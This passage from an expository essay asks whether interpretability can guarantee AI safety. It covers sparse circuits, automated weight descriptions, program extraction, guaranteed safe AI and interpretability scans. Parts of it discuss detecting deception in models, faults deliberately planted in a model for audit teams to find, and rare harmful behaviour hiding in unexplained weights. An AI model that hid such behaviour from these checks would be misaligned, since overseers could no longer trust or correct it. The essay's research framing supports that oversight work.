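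The next table adds pairs of weights, assuming that each unit has 20 incoming and 20 outgoing connections.

| What people read | Number | Person-years at one minute each |
|---|---|---|
| Single weights | 10 million | 83 |
| Pairs that meet at a unit | 200 million | 1,700 |
| All possible pairs | 50 trillion | 420 million |

Sparse connections help a lot because they show which pairs of components can interact directly. But many behaviours, including closing a string correctly, depend on longer chains of interactions.

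One minute per weight is also optimistic. Leo Gao's team took about a day to work through the nine connections of the string-closing circuit, and at that pace ten million connections would take about 4,400 years. That forecast is too high, because these were early attempts that included experiments to check each description, and later readers could reuse what the team learned. But the team chose circuits that looked simple, and others may take longer.

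A commenter on Filan's post thought this kind of understanding would be extremely hard to achieve. Despite a lot of training in computer science, the commenter did not understand a laptop mechanistically, even though engineers design laptops to be understandable. Filan replied that a system has to be transparent only to its developers, and that as far as he knew this was possible for laptops. A further comment expressed doubt that anyone understands how a laptop loads a website down to its logic gates. People manage by working in layers, so chip designers and browser programmers ignore the details of each other's work.

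Describing a network at several levels of abstraction would make it manageable to read, but the commenter objected that every such description omits details that could contain faults. Programmers create bugs even in code they wrote entirely themselves. This is a serious objection to treating an understanding of the parts as a guarantee, since software bugs usually come from combinations that nobody thought about. It is a weaker objection to reading models in general, because people who understand code find many bugs that tests miss.

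The commenter also estimated that a model people had read in full could cost 100 times as much as an unread one, even if the work of reading grew only in proportion to the model's size. Filan replied that nobody knew how hard it was to read a model because few people had tried. He also expected planning to use crisper algorithms than image recognition, which would make it easier to describe. Both views assume that people do most of the reading.

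### Who checks an automated reader

A language model can describe weights much faster than a person can. The method of Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim produces up to 100 candidate functions per weight, so ten million weights would produce up to a billion functions, too many for people to check individually.

People may not have to trust the language model that writes the descriptions. Nobody can factor RSA-2048, but a computer could check a proposed pair of factors instantly by multiplying them. Similarly, in Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim's method, a language model writes the functions and a fixed procedure scores every one. The functions sometimes contained minor hallucinations, but a false description that predicted nothing would fail.

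The check is statistical, however, which limits what it can guarantee. It measures how a weight affects predictions on a sample of text, and the new text used for testing came from the same distribution. Suppose some weights help the model recognise the factors of RSA-2048. Those factors appear nowhere in the sample, so the weights might be scored as having no measurable effect. Removing parts of a network to see what they do is a kind of testing, and like other testing it can miss behaviour that the sampled inputs don't trigger.

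Even if an automated reader described 99.9% of ten million weights correctly, 10,000 descriptions would be wrong. The current rate is far lower, since only 15% of the nonzero weights in OpenAI's sparse model had reliable descriptions.

Filan sets a stricter rule for any tool that decides whether a system is safe to deploy. The tool should be an algorithm people already trust, or a machine-learning system that people have already made transparent and verified. Developers could build in stages, using a small verified reader to check a larger one. The rule avoids relying on one opaque system to certify another, but nobody has yet verified a language model that can write such descriptions, so the first stage is missing.

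### Spotting a bad price

Even a completely readable model helps only if people notice its flaws. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments to test this, with 3,800 people recruited online. Participants estimated apartment prices with the help of a linear model that used either two or eight inputs. Both groups saw the same predictions, but only one group also saw the model's formula.

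The formula's obvious weakness is that it adds $350,000 for every bathroom, however few bedrooms the apartment has. The researchers therefore included a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms, which the model greatly overpriced.

| Experiment | People | Design | Correction of the overpriced apartment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | New York prices | Worse with the formula visible |
| 2 | 750 | Prices reduced to typical US levels | Worse with the formula visible |
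| 3 | 1,000 | People priced each apartment before seeing the model | No clear difference |
| 4, no warning | 397 | People saw no message about unusual apartments | Worse with the formula visible |
| 4, warning | 403 | A message pointed out the unusual number of bathrooms | No clear difference |

People who saw the two-input formula were better at predicting the model's output. But they did not follow the model more closely on ordinary apartments, where doing so would have made their estimates more accurate. The last two experiments suggest that the visible formula distracted people from the apartment. People who had already studied the apartment, or who received a warning, did no worse when they saw the formula.

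The participants were not experts, and they used one simple model for one task, so trained auditors might do much better. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues themselves designed the three-bathroom apartment by working out from the formula where the model would fail. Leo Gao's team similarly used the bracket circuit to predict errors on long lists. Reading seems to work better for people searching a model for faults than for people using it to decide one case after another. It may therefore help a developer who wants a guarantee before deployment more than a judge or doctor who is supposed to catch mistakes afterwards.

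### Extracting programs and proving things about them

Some researchers want to automate most of the process. In 2023, Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro proposed that a neural network first learn a skill, and that automated tools then extract what it had learned as ordinary code. Other tools would search for a proof that the code meets a specification, and a small program would check the proof. Developers would need to trust only the proof checker and the specification, even if a powerful and untrusted AI did everything else.

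*Opening the AI black box* (2024) describes MIPS, an early tool for the extraction step. It works on *recurrent networks*, which read an input one item at a time and update a hidden state after each. Suppose such a network reads a string of zeros and ones and reports whether the number of ones so far is odd. If its hidden states cluster around two points, MIPS can label the clusters 0 and 1 and record how each input moves the network between them.

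| Current state | Input | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

It then searches for a formula that fits the table, in this case "the next state is 1 if the state and the input differ", and writes it as a line of Python. This code is right for strings of every length, because it is right for an empty string and each new digit changes the state exactly when it should. The original network might still fail on a very long string if small numerical errors pushed its state away from the two points, so the guarantee applies only if developers run the code instead of the network.

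MIPS solved 32 of 62 small algorithmic tasks. GPT-4 solved 30 by writing code, and the two together solved 43. Newer language models are much better at writing programs, so the comparison with GPT-4 is weak evidence of the method's value today. The larger question is whether extraction can work for skills that nobody knows how to program, such as understanding a conversation. The extracted program might be millions of lines of tangled code. A proof checker can handle code that no person can follow, but someone still has to specify what the code should do.

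In 2024, David Dalrymple and colleagues described a broader programme called *guaranteed safe AI*. It has three components: a mathematical model of the world, a specification of which outcomes are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a proof that the system meets the specification in the modelled world. If the verifier checks each proposed plan rather than the network that produced it, the network could stay opaque.

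Engineers may be able to model how a chemical plant's valves and heaters affect its temperature, and prove that a controller never lets it exceed a limit. For a system that gives people medical or political advice, the model would have to describe how human bodies or societies respond, and the proof would be only as reliable as that description. Filan's reasons for distrusting simulated tests apply here too, because it is hard to model people who learn from the system and try to exploit it. Guaranteed safe AI therefore looks most promising for machines with limited, well-understood effects, and least developed for the general-purpose systems that cause the most concern.

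### The unexplained tenth

In practice, a readable model would probably still be partly unexplained. If its builders can explain 90% of it, what remains unknown depends on what that percentage measures.

If "90 percent understood" means 90 percent of the nonzero weights, a model with ten million of them has a million that nobody understands. Those million weights could form more than 100,000 circuits the size of the string-closing one.

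If it measures performance, researchers replace the model with their explanation and see how much predictive ability survives. The table uses invented losses.

| Predictor | Loss | Share of the improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Word frequencies only | 7.0 | 0% |
| Small, old language model | 3.5 | 70% |
| Explanation of the strongest model | 2.5 | 90% |
| Previous generation's best model | 2.1 | 98% |
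| Strongest model | 2.0 | 100% |

An explanation that predicts text less well than the previous generation's model might leave out everything new about the strongest model. In *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, a discussion between researchers, one participant estimated that an explanation capturing less than 98% of GPT-4's performance would perform only at the level of GPT-3.5. The participant had not checked the figure carefully, but worried that a 90% explanation would cover only behaviour that was never a safety concern.

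Another participant replied that the difference between the two models probably lies in a few crucial places, and that explaining an important part of a behaviour can be enough. That is reasonable for investigating a known problem, such as why a model invents facts. It does not help researchers rule out a problem they haven't thought of, and the same participant expected that listing every feature to exclude deception would require explaining about 99.9%.

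Even that may be too low, because rare events barely affect an average. If a harmful behaviour occurs on one token in a million and lowers the loss there by 10, it lowers the average loss by 0.00001, or 0.0002% of the improvement in the table. An explanation could therefore cover 99.9% of performance and omit this behaviour.

A limit on the worst case would be more useful than a high average. Suppose a model must choose between refusing and complying, and its named concepts make the logit for refusing 3 higher than the logit for complying. If the unexplained remainder can never change this difference by more than 2, the model will refuse whatever the remainder contains. If the remainder is small on average but has no upper limit, it could reverse the decision on some input. Designers could build in a limit by restricting the remainder to a fixed range, though this would probably make the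 model less accurate. The limit would still not protect against named concepts that carry the wrong information.

### Evidence short of proof

Amodei has a less demanding aim: something like a brain scan for models that would be highly likely to find a wide range of problems, including deception and weaknesses that let users bypass safeguards. He says that partial progress in interpretability is useful because each advance makes faults easier to diagnose. Anthropic's stated goal is for interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027.

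The value of such a scan depends on how many dangerous models it catches. Suppose developers initially put the chance that a model is dangerous at 10%, and the scan raises a false alarm on 5% of safe models.

| Dangerous models the scan catches | Chance of danger after a clean scan |
|---|---|
| 60% | 4.5% |
| 90% | 1.2% |
| 99% | 0.1% |

A scan that catches 90% reduces the risk by a factor of almost nine, which is a large benefit but far from a guarantee. Measuring the catch rate is difficult. Anthropic had one team plant a fault in a model and asked others to find it. Several teams succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools, but planted faults may be easier to find than ones that arise in training. Amodei also writes that Anthropic had found 30 million features in a medium-sized model and that even a small model may contain a billion concepts, so the known features could be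 3% of the total or less.

These scans work on ordinary dense models, so they don't require interpretable architectures. Sparse models could still contribute through the bridges that Leo Gao and colleagues propose for narrow behaviours such as deception or refusal. Developers could use a bridged sparse model in a *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The sparse model could give reviewers a specific mechanism to examine and predictions to test. It would prove nothing about the dense model's other behaviours, and even for the bridged ones, the argument would depend on how closely the two models match.

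Daniel Kokotajlo, who writes forecasts about AI, raised the main difficulty in a comment on Gao and colleagues' announcement. He presumed that the circuitry for a model's high-level goals and principles would be far larger than the circuit that closes strings. A safety case about deception would depend on finding circuits of that kind, which nobody has yet done in a sparse model.
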